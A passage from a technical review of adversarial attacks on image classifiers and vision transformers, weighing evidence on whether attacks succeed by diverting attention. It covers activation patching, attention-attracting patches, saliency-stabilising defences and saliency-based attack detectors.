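Two networks can therefore give nearly the same answers with entirely different maps. The original network's maps could still be right, because the retrained network may have come to rely on different internal signals. But one can't infer a network's maps from its behaviour, or the reverse. One could test the hypothesis by attacking the original network and using the same perturbations on the retrained one. If the perturbations fool both equally often, the place that the maps highlight probably has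 little to do with why the perturbations work.

### Removing part of the picture

A more direct approach is to change something and measure the effect on the network's answer. Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*. They used an image generator to make pictures with a main subject and a less prominent second object, the "carrier", where the attack could also make its changes. In one example, the subject is a teapot, the wrong class is "castle" and the carrier is a castle in the background. The Grad-CAM map for "castle" is brightest on the carrier, but Jiang and colleagues write that Grad-CAM only helps to locate evidence and doesn't establish causal contribution.

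To measure the carrier's contribution, they painted its visible part white and ran the picture through the network again. The wrong class's logit fell in 1,143 of 1,163 images (98.3 per cent). Of the 1,130 attacks that had produced the chosen class, 597 (52.8 per cent) no longer did. The figure was 51.0 per cent when the carrier was an object of a class other than the chosen one, such as a minivan in an attack aimed at "ambulance".

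So most of these attacks needed the second object, which is close to what diversion would require. In the other 47 per cent, enough evidence for the wrong class remained elsewhere, possibly on the subject itself. However, Jiang and colleagues didn't whiten an equally large area elsewhere for comparison. The wrong class's logit fell further when the white area was larger, as it might for any part of the picture. They also recorded only that logit. Recording the subject's logit as well would have shown whether it rose when the carrier disappeared, and so whether the carrier had been suppressing it.

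Restoring the original pixels in an ordinary adversarial example avoids adding a white box. Xu and colleagues' block-by-block results, which cover both logits, are therefore better evidence about where attacks act than most of the maps.

### Restoring activity inside the network

Activation patching can trace an attack's effects beyond the input pixels into the network's later layers. A researcher runs the clean and attacked images through the network and saves the activations. The researcher then runs the attacked image again, replacing the activations at one chosen place with those from the clean image. If the network now gives the right answer, the attack depended on the changed activations there. Inserting the attacked image's activations into a run of the clean image tests whether the change at that place is enough to cause the error.

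Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SteerTrace*, applied both swaps to attacks on robots. They studied world action models, which predict the next few frames of video along with the robot's next movements. A single perturbation of at most 4/255, added to every camera frame, pushed the robot's movements towards a target and reduced its success at tasks to nearly zero. If $T$ is how far the attack moves the action towards the target, the two measures are

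$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{T_{\text{after restoring clean activity}}}{T} \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{T_{\text{after injecting attacked activity}}}{T}$$

For an image classifier, $T$ could be the change in the cat logit minus the ship logit. In the first four-cell example, adding 3 to the cat map's empty corner moves this difference from −2 to 1, so $T$ is 3. Restoring the corner reduces $T$ to 0, so the corner has a necessity of 1. Restoring the cell with the ship leaves $T$ at 3, so that cell has a necessity of 0. For the attack that adds its evidence on the ship, the necessity is 0 for the corner and 1 for the ship's cell. Recording each logit separately would also show whether the attack had weakened "ship" or only strengthened "cat".

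Two of Dai and colleagues' results bear on the earlier arguments about images, although robot controllers may behave differently from classifiers. In five of the models, the part that chooses the movement reads the predicted video. Restoring these models' internal activity for the predicted frames removed 61 to 94 per cent of the attack's effect. Dai and colleagues then required the attack to leave the predicted video almost unchanged. In three of the five models, the attack then worked by another route. Restoring the activity for the predicted frames removed only 9 to 15 per cent of its effect, while restoring it for the current frame removed 87 to 99 per cent. An attack designed to leave a saliency map in place might also switch routes. In that case, its success would show that a network can err without the map moving, but not how ordinary attacks on that network work.

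The other result is that, in seven models, removing a small set of directions from the change in internal activity cancelled 96 to 99 per cent of the effect, although those directions held only 11 to 18 per cent of the change's energy (its summed squares). If image classifiers behave similarly, the brightest parts of Vargas and Su's propagation maps could be mostly irrelevant to the error, which might explain why the maps of failed attacks looked so much like those of successful ones.

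Work of this kind on ordinary image classifiers seems scarce. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) comes fairly close. It traces which connections inside a vision transformer are responsible for recognising a class and uses them to steer the network. Its topics include typographic attacks, in which misleading words appear in the picture. Stevinson and colleagues measured an attack's effect on every class, but not where in the image that effect arose.

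Activation patching also needs controls. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) restores clean activity in language models given text with typing errors and similar noise. It compares the effect of restoring each layer with two controls. Restoring every layer should repair nearly all the model's errors, and inserting random noise should repair almost none. If restoring every layer repairs less than 80 per cent, the paper treats the results for that model as exploratory.

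The network may also never produce a mixture of clean and attacked activity on its own, so its response to one can be misleading. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying networks that score text, therefore flags patched activations that are unusually far from the normal range. For adversarial images, restoring the same cells after a failed attack would show how much the swap alone changes the two logits.

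## Attacks and defences built on attention

If adversarial attacks work by diverting attention, moving a network's attention should cause errors and holding it in place should prevent them. Ghorbani and colleagues' perturbations shifted saliency maps substantially without changing the network's answer, which counts against the first prediction. But researchers computed those maps after the network had answered, whereas self-attention in a vision transformer helps produce the answer. An attack that redirects self-attention therefore changes how the network processes the image.

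### How a patch attracts self-attention

A vision transformer turns each small square of an image into a token, which is a list of numbers. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 tokens, each from a square of 16 by 16 pixels. In every self-attention layer, each token has a query, a key and a value, which the network computes from the token's numbers. The score $Z_{ij}$ measures how well token $i$'s query matches token $j$'s key. The softmax function turns the scores into weights, and token $i$ receives a weighted average of the values $v_j$:

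$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp Z_{ij}}{\sum_k \exp Z_{ik}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

If all 196 scores are equal, each token gets a weight of about 0.5 per cent. A token whose score is 5 higher than the rest gets 43 per cent, and one whose score is 10 higher gets 99 per cent. An adversarial patch covering one square can therefore supply nearly all the information the other tokens receive, if its key matches their queries.

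Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) explained in *Give Me Your Attention* how one key can match many queries at once. In a trained transformer, the queries can form one cluster and the keys another, some distance away. Moving a single key towards the queries then makes it the best match for most queries.

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, compared a transformer, DeiT-small, with a ResNet-50 of similar size that they had trained in the same way. They replaced one or more squares of each image with adversarial patterns.

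| Adversarial squares | ResNet-50 misclassifies | DeiT-small misclassifies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| 2 | 59.3% | 95.4% |
| 4 | 87.2% | 100% |

Ordinary damage such as noise or blur had the opposite effect. With 96 of the 196 squares damaged, DeiT-small misclassified 7.4 per cent of images and the ResNet 18.2 per cent. The transformer's self-attention gave little weight to the damaged squares but concentrated on the adversarial ones. A pattern therefore has to suit the network's queries to attract self-attention, not just look out of place, which makes Vargas and Su's comparison with a blinking light less apt.

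Gu and colleagues also drew plain gradient maps for the wrong class. On DeiT-small, an adversarial patch held only 2.21 per cent of the map's total brightness, though that was about four times its share of the image. On the ResNet it held 0.55 per cent, about the same as an average image patch, so the adversarial patches fooled the ResNet without standing out on this map.

To check that self-attention was responsible for the difference, Gu and colleagues divided the scores by a number greater than 1 before applying softmax. Dividing by 2, for example, shrinks a lead of 10 to 5, so the leading token's weight falls from 99 to 43 per cent. This smoothing made the transformers harder to fool and reduced accuracy on clean images only slightly. Results from two other designs support the same explanation. Swin Transformers, which restrict self-attention to small regions, were about as robust as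 convolutional networks. MLP-Mixer, which takes the same squares as input but has no self-attention, misclassified 31.4 per cent of attacked images, close to the ResNet's rate.

This is good evidence that self-attention makes transformers more vulnerable to patches. But patches still fooled MLP-Mixer on almost a third of images, so they can work without self-attention. Smoothing also limits how much any one token can contribute, so it should help whether the patch distracts the network or carries strong evidence for the wrong class.

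### What moving self-attention adds

An attacker can fool a transformer by changing the values that a patch contributes or the attention weights that determine how much those values affect other tokens. Lovisotto and colleagues found that ordinary gradient attacks mostly work through the values. On one photograph, the gradient through the attention weights was typically about a twentieth as large as the gradient through the values. They attribute this to softmax, which hardly responds to small changes in the scores once one token has most of the weight.

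They then gave the attack a second goal, to draw self-attention to the patch. The patch covered one square in the top left corner of each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

| Network | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, ordinary patch | Accuracy, patch that also attracts self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 13.5% | 2.6% |
| ViT-T | 73.5% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| DeiT-T | 69.4% | 19.8% | 11.7% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 36.0% | 33.7% |

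The ordinary patch caused most of the drop in accuracy in every case. On ViT-B, a better search method lowered accuracy to 3.1 per cent without the second goal, so part of the second goal's benefit may come from making the search easier.

These results seem to conflict with Gu and colleagues' finding that ordinary patches do attract self-attention. One possible reason is that Gu and colleagues ran their attack for 10,000 steps, while Lovisotto and colleagues ran theirs for 250. Even a small gradient through the attention weights can change them a lot over enough steps.

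The best evidence that moving self-attention can cause errors by itself comes from DETR, an object detector that combines a convolutional network with a transformer. Lovisotto and colleagues optimised some patches only to attract self-attention in the transformer's first layer, without using the detector's output. On a version of DETR built on a ResNet-101, a patch covering less than 0.64 per cent of the image lowered average precision, a score out of 100 for finding and labelling objects, from 54.4 to 2.1. A patch optimised in the ordinary way lowered it only to 31.8. The scoring excluded objects that the patch mostly covered, so the detector was missing objects elsewhere whose pixels had not changed.

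This is very close to what Vargas and Su described. It also goes against Brown and colleagues' expectation that a patch would leave the rest of a detector's output unchanged, although they had in mind a toaster patch, not one designed to hide other objects. The effect was much weaker on a version built on a ResNet-50, where the attention-only patch lowered the score from 53.0 to 29.5 and the ordinary one to 34.9. With smaller patches, attracting self-attention alone worked no better than the ordinary attack on that version. The test used only 100 images. The errors were missed objects, and diverting attention may not be enough to make a classifier label a ship as a cat.

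### A-SAGE

A more recent attack, A-SAGE (Zheng, Li and Liu, 2026, *Manipulating the Mind's Eye*), perturbs the whole image and is designed to move the model's attention as well as change its answer. It adds two goals to an ordinary attack. One is to spread the transformer's self-attention over all the tokens. The other is to change a relevance map, which traces a class's score back to the squares of the image, so that the object fades and the background brightens.

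Zheng and colleagues made A-SAGE perturbations on one network and tested them on others. Perturbations made on a transformer called CaiT-S fooled ViT-B on 79.4 per cent of images and ResNet-50 on 49.7 per cent, compared with 16.7 and 40.4 per cent for the best of the competing attacks made on CaiT-S. The advantage depended on the source network. A-SAGE perturbations made on ViT-B fooled ResNet-50 on only 21.6 per cent of images, less than most competing attacks.

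To find out what the attention goals contributed, the researchers removed them and ran the attack again, this time using a version of DeiT as the source model. The table shows average success rates.

| Goals of the attack | Transformers | Convolutional networks | MLP networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer only | 75.97% | 30.62% | 59.78% |
| Wrong answer and scattered self-attention | 79.92% | 36.50% | 64.55% |
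| Wrong answer and altered relevance map | 80.04% | 36.85% | 64.95% |
| All three | 83.01% | 39.90% | 68.20% |

The attention goals helped, but the attack achieved most of its success without them. They also helped slightly more on convolutional and MLP networks (about 9 and 8 percentage points) than on transformers (7 points). Convolutional and MLP networks have no self-attention, so the gain there can't come from redirecting it. Zheng and colleagues suggest that scattering attention keeps the attack from relying too heavily on quirks of the source network, which would explain the gain without assuming that attention is diverted. Adding a goal that discourages such reliance without involving attention would help test this.

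Adding an attention goal to an attack makes little difference on convolutional networks too. In *Attention, Please! Adversarial Defense via Activation Rectification and Preservation*, Wu, Sang and colleagues (2022) attacked an Inception v3 with a version of PGD that also pushed the Grad-CAM map away from its original region. The network's accuracy was 10.8 per cent under this attack, compared with 13.6 per cent under plain PGD. Adding the same goal to another attack lowered accuracy from 3.8 to 3.3 per cent.

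### Successful and failed attacks

Wu and colleagues also made a comparison that the 2021 test lacked. They attacked 38,245 ImageNet photographs that the Inception network classified correctly, using one step towards the class the network considered least likely. The attack succeeded on 74.1 per cent of them. For each photograph, they took the brightest cells of the 8 by 8 Grad-CAM grid before and after the attack, and divided the number of cells in both sets by the number in at least one.

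| Brightest cells compared | Overlap, successful attacks | Overlap, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.393 | 0.574 |
| 10 | 0.490 | 0.677 |
| 20 | 0.609 | 0.766 |

These overlaps mean that, of the five brightest cells, roughly 2.8 stayed among the brightest after a successful attack and 3.6 after a failed one. Two random sets would have an overlap of about 0.04. Another method, LIME, which estimates the importance of regions by altering them and measuring how the prediction changes, gave the same pattern.

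This is some of the best evidence for a link between attention and misclassification, because it covers thousands of images and includes failed attacks. But the difference is modest, and most of the brightest cells remained so even when the attack succeeded. If the maps are drawn for the predicted class, the change of class explains part of the difference. If they are drawn for the true class, as in the paper's opening illustration, the result fits a loss of attention to the ship better than it fits the Pixel Attack pattern, in which the ship map stays intact. In either case, the shift in attention could be an effect of the attack's success rather than its cause.

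### Training networks to hold attention in place

A defence that keeps a network's attention from moving under attack can help test whether that movement causes the misclassification or results from it. Wu and colleagues added two penalties to adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images. One discourages changes in the network's Grad-CAM map under attack. The other encourages the map to cover everything the network relies on, by pushing the output to change as much as possible when the highlighted region is hidden.

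On CIFAR-10, the penalties raised accuracy under 100 steps of PGD from 44.72 to 48.49 per cent, with no loss on clean images. On ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 16, accuracy under attack rose from 0.0 to only 1.3 per cent, and clean accuracy fell from 55.37 to 46.48 per cent. Against another gradient attack, ImageNet accuracy rose from 0.28 to 18.05 per cent. The penalties usually help when added to adversarial training, but many attacks still succeed.

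Boopathy and colleagues tried to make networks robust without adversarial training. Their theorem implies that an attack fails if the combined change in the CAM maps of the true and wrong classes is too small. Since a defender doesn't know which wrong class an attacker will choose, they penalised changes in the maps of all wrong classes, giving more weight to those to which the network assigned higher probabilities. They trained one version on perturbations that change the maps as much as possible and another on perturbations that cause misclassification. The table gives accuracy on 200 CIFAR-10 images under 200 steps of PGD.

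| Training | Clean | $\varepsilon = 4$ | $\varepsilon = 8$ | $\varepsilon = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.5% | 7.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Adversarial training | 72.0% | 48.5% | 17.0% | 8.5% |
| Stable true-class map only | 68.5% | 36.0% | 6.5% | 2.5% |
| Stable maps, trained on disturbed maps | 73.5% | 48.5% | 27.0% | 21.0% |
| Stable maps, trained on misclassifications | 69.0% | 46.5% | 29.0% | 22.0% |

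At $\varepsilon = 8$, the limit used in training, stable maps gave accuracies of 27 and 29 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for adversarial training. At smaller limits the methods performed about equally. But the adversarial training here was weak. Mądry and colleagues' network and Wu and colleagues' version both kept about 45 per cent accuracy at the same limit, though the networks were different and the attacks used fewer steps.

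Stabilising only the true class's map gave almost no protection at $\varepsilon = 8$. This is consistent with an attack being able to leave the ship map alone and succeed by changing the cat map. The result doesn't show that the cat's evidence has to appear somewhere else, because the penalty counts every change in a map, including changes in strength. It would penalise the earlier rescaling and corner attacks about equally, although only the corner attack moved attention.

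To test diversion itself, a defence could divide each map by its total before comparing the maps, so that training penalised changes in where the evidence lies but not in its overall strength. If diversion causes the errors, a network trained this way should resist attacks about as well as one trained on the full maps. If it remained easy to fool, the benefit in Boopathy and colleagues' experiment would have come from keeping the logits stable.

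These accuracies are several years old, and accuracy under PGD is only an upper limit on accuracy under stronger attacks. Wu and colleagues mention AutoAttack, a more automated combination of attacks, but tested their defence on older ones. Zheng and colleagues tested A-SAGE on networks without such defences. It is therefore still unknown whether attention-preserving training would withstand an attack that targets the maps directly.

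### Why robust networks have clearer maps

Robust networks also tend to have saliency maps that look more like the object in the image. It is tempting to conclude that they resist attacks because they pay better attention. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, offered a different explanation. They measured how well the gradient map of the predicted class's score $S$ lines up with the image $x$:

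$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\left|x^T \nabla_x S\right|}{\lVert \nabla_x S \rVert}$$

In a linear classifier with two classes and no constant term, this equals the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the label. For example, an image might have two pixels, (3, 4), and a classifier might label it "ship" when its score is positive. With weights (1, 0), the score is 3 and the attacker must move the image a distance of 3. With weights (0.6, 0.8), which point in the same direction as the image, the score and the distance are both 5. The more robust classifier has the gradient map that looks more like the image, although no attack can change either classifier's map.

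To see whether real networks behave similarly, Etmann and colleagues trained several versions of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a penalty on large gradients. More robust versions had better aligned maps on average, but within a single version, how well an image's map aligned had no visible relationship to how hard the image was to attack. A well-aligned map is therefore a reasonable sign that a network is robust, but a poor guide to whether a particular photograph is hard to attack. On handwritten digits, the relationship held for individual images, probably because those networks were closer to linear. The study tested only one way of making networks robust, so the pattern might differ under adversarial training.

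### Detecting attacks from saliency maps

A defender could also leave the network unchanged and look for signs of diverted attention. In *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) trained a second network to tell clean images from attacked ones, using each image and its gradient map. It detected 99 to 100 per cent of attacked handwritten digits, 91 to 98 per cent of attacked CIFAR-10 images and 84 to 94 per cent of attacked photographs from ten ImageNet classes.

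The detector did worse on attacks that differed from its training examples. On CIFAR-10, a detector trained on the largest FGSM perturbations was right only 58 per cent of the time on the smallest, not much better than guessing. One trained on the smallest was right 91 per cent of the time on the largest. Detectors also transferred poorly, in either direction, between FGSM, which changes every pixel, and an attack that changes a few pixels strongly.

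These detectors saw the image as well as the map, so they could have recognised the perturbation itself. Zhang, Yang and colleagues report that a detector using only the network's first layer of feature maps caught 99 per cent of attacks, so saliency evidently wasn't necessary for detection. They added saliency because an attacker who knew about the simpler detector could fool both it and the classifier almost every time. Existing attacks of that kind didn't apply directly to the version with saliency, but this doesn't show that no such attack would work.

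Yap, Xu and Prabhu (2019), in *On Detecting Adversarial Inputs with Entropy of Saliency Maps*, proposed a simpler test based on entropy, which they expected to be higher for scattered maps. The average entropy was 15.27 bits for clean ImageNet images and 15.46 to 15.51 bits for attacked ones. If the maps had the usual 224 by 224 pixels, the maximum is about 15.6 bits, so even the clean maps were close to it. They gave no detection rate and no measure of how much entropy varies between images, so the average difference of about 0.2 bits could separate the two groups well or hardly at all.

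Both methods have a more basic problem with attacks that leave little on the saliency map for a detector to notice, such as those that Zhang and colleagues made in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*. Such attacks can also be made without the network's gradients. In *Unveiling Vulnerabilities in Interpretable Deep Learning Systems with Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2023), attacks on ResNet and DenseNet models produced CAM maps that were difficult to distinguish from those of clean images.

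Boopathy and colleagues' theorem is little help to a detector because it concerns how much the maps change, and a detector has no clean version of the image for comparison. The detector must decide whether a map looks unusual from that map alone. A-SAGE makes this harder. In one example, it changed a network's answer for a cup of espresso to "eggnog", and the attention map moved from the dark liquid to the white froth. Someone who saw only that map might find the answer reasonable.

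### Why a defence stops one attack and not another

The attacks differ in the size and shape of their perturbations, which may fully explain the poor transfer between detectors. The poor transfer therefore does not clearly support the 2021 suggestion by Kotyan and Vargas that differences in saliency help to explain why a defence can stop one attack but not another.

Kotyan and Vargas's own robustness study provides evidence for this simpler account. They attacked 100 CIFAR-10 images without using gradients, changing either a few pixels by any amount or every pixel by a limited amount. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

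| Network | 1 pixel | 5 pixels | Every pixel by up to 1 | Every pixel by up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet | 12% | 73% | 33% | 76% |
| Network trained on PGD examples | 22% | 66% | 3% | 25% |

Training on PGD examples gave strong protection against small changes to every pixel, even though the attack searched for these changes differently from PGD. The training gave little or no protection against changes to a few pixels. Kotyan and Vargas attribute this to the kind of perturbation used in training and don't mention saliency.

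There is also a mathematical reason to expect such gaps. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, studied a classifier with one strong input and many weak ones. Suppose the strong input is usually 1 for ships and −1 for cats, while each of 10,000 weak, noisy inputs averages 0.02 for ships and −0.02 for cats. For a ship, the weak inputs add up to about 200, with typical variation of 100, so the sign of their sum alone identifies the class correctly about 98 per cent of the time.

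Lowering every input by 0.04 reverses the sign of the weak inputs' average but barely affects the strong input, while lowering only the strong input by 2 reverses its sign but barely affects the sum. A classifier can therefore resist small changes to every input by relying on the strong input, or one large change by relying on the weak ones. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier for this task can do both. Averaged over the two kinds of attack, any classifier's error rate is at least 50 per cent, no better than always giving the same answer.

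The trade-off between robustness to different kinds of perturbation is less severe on real images. Tramèr and Boneh found that training on several kinds at once usually lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points compared with training on each separately. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports a training method that reached 47.0 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could choose among three kinds of limit on the perturbation, compared with 40.6 per cent for earlier methods. The method trains on a wider range of perturbations but does not control attention.

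If differences in saliency were the main reason that defences fail to carry over to unfamiliar attacks, keeping saliency maps stable should help. Boopathy and colleagues' results give mixed support. On a small CIFAR-10 network, keeping the maps stable gave 26.0 and 29.5 per cent accuracy under an unfamiliar attack on compressed images, compared with 23.0 per cent for adversarial training. Under an attack that overlays striped patterns, it gave 16.0 and 13.0 per cent, compared with 19.0 for adversarial training.

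A perturbation's size and shape therefore explain the known gaps better than saliency does. Both explanations could be true, since a perturbation's shape presumably affects how it distorts the saliency maps. To separate them, researchers could attack the same defended network with ordinary PGD and with a version that keeps the maps in place, under the same per-pixel limit, and compare only perturbations that work equally well on an undefended network. If the defence stopped one attack much more often than the other, the difference in how they distort attention would explain a gap that size and shape could not.
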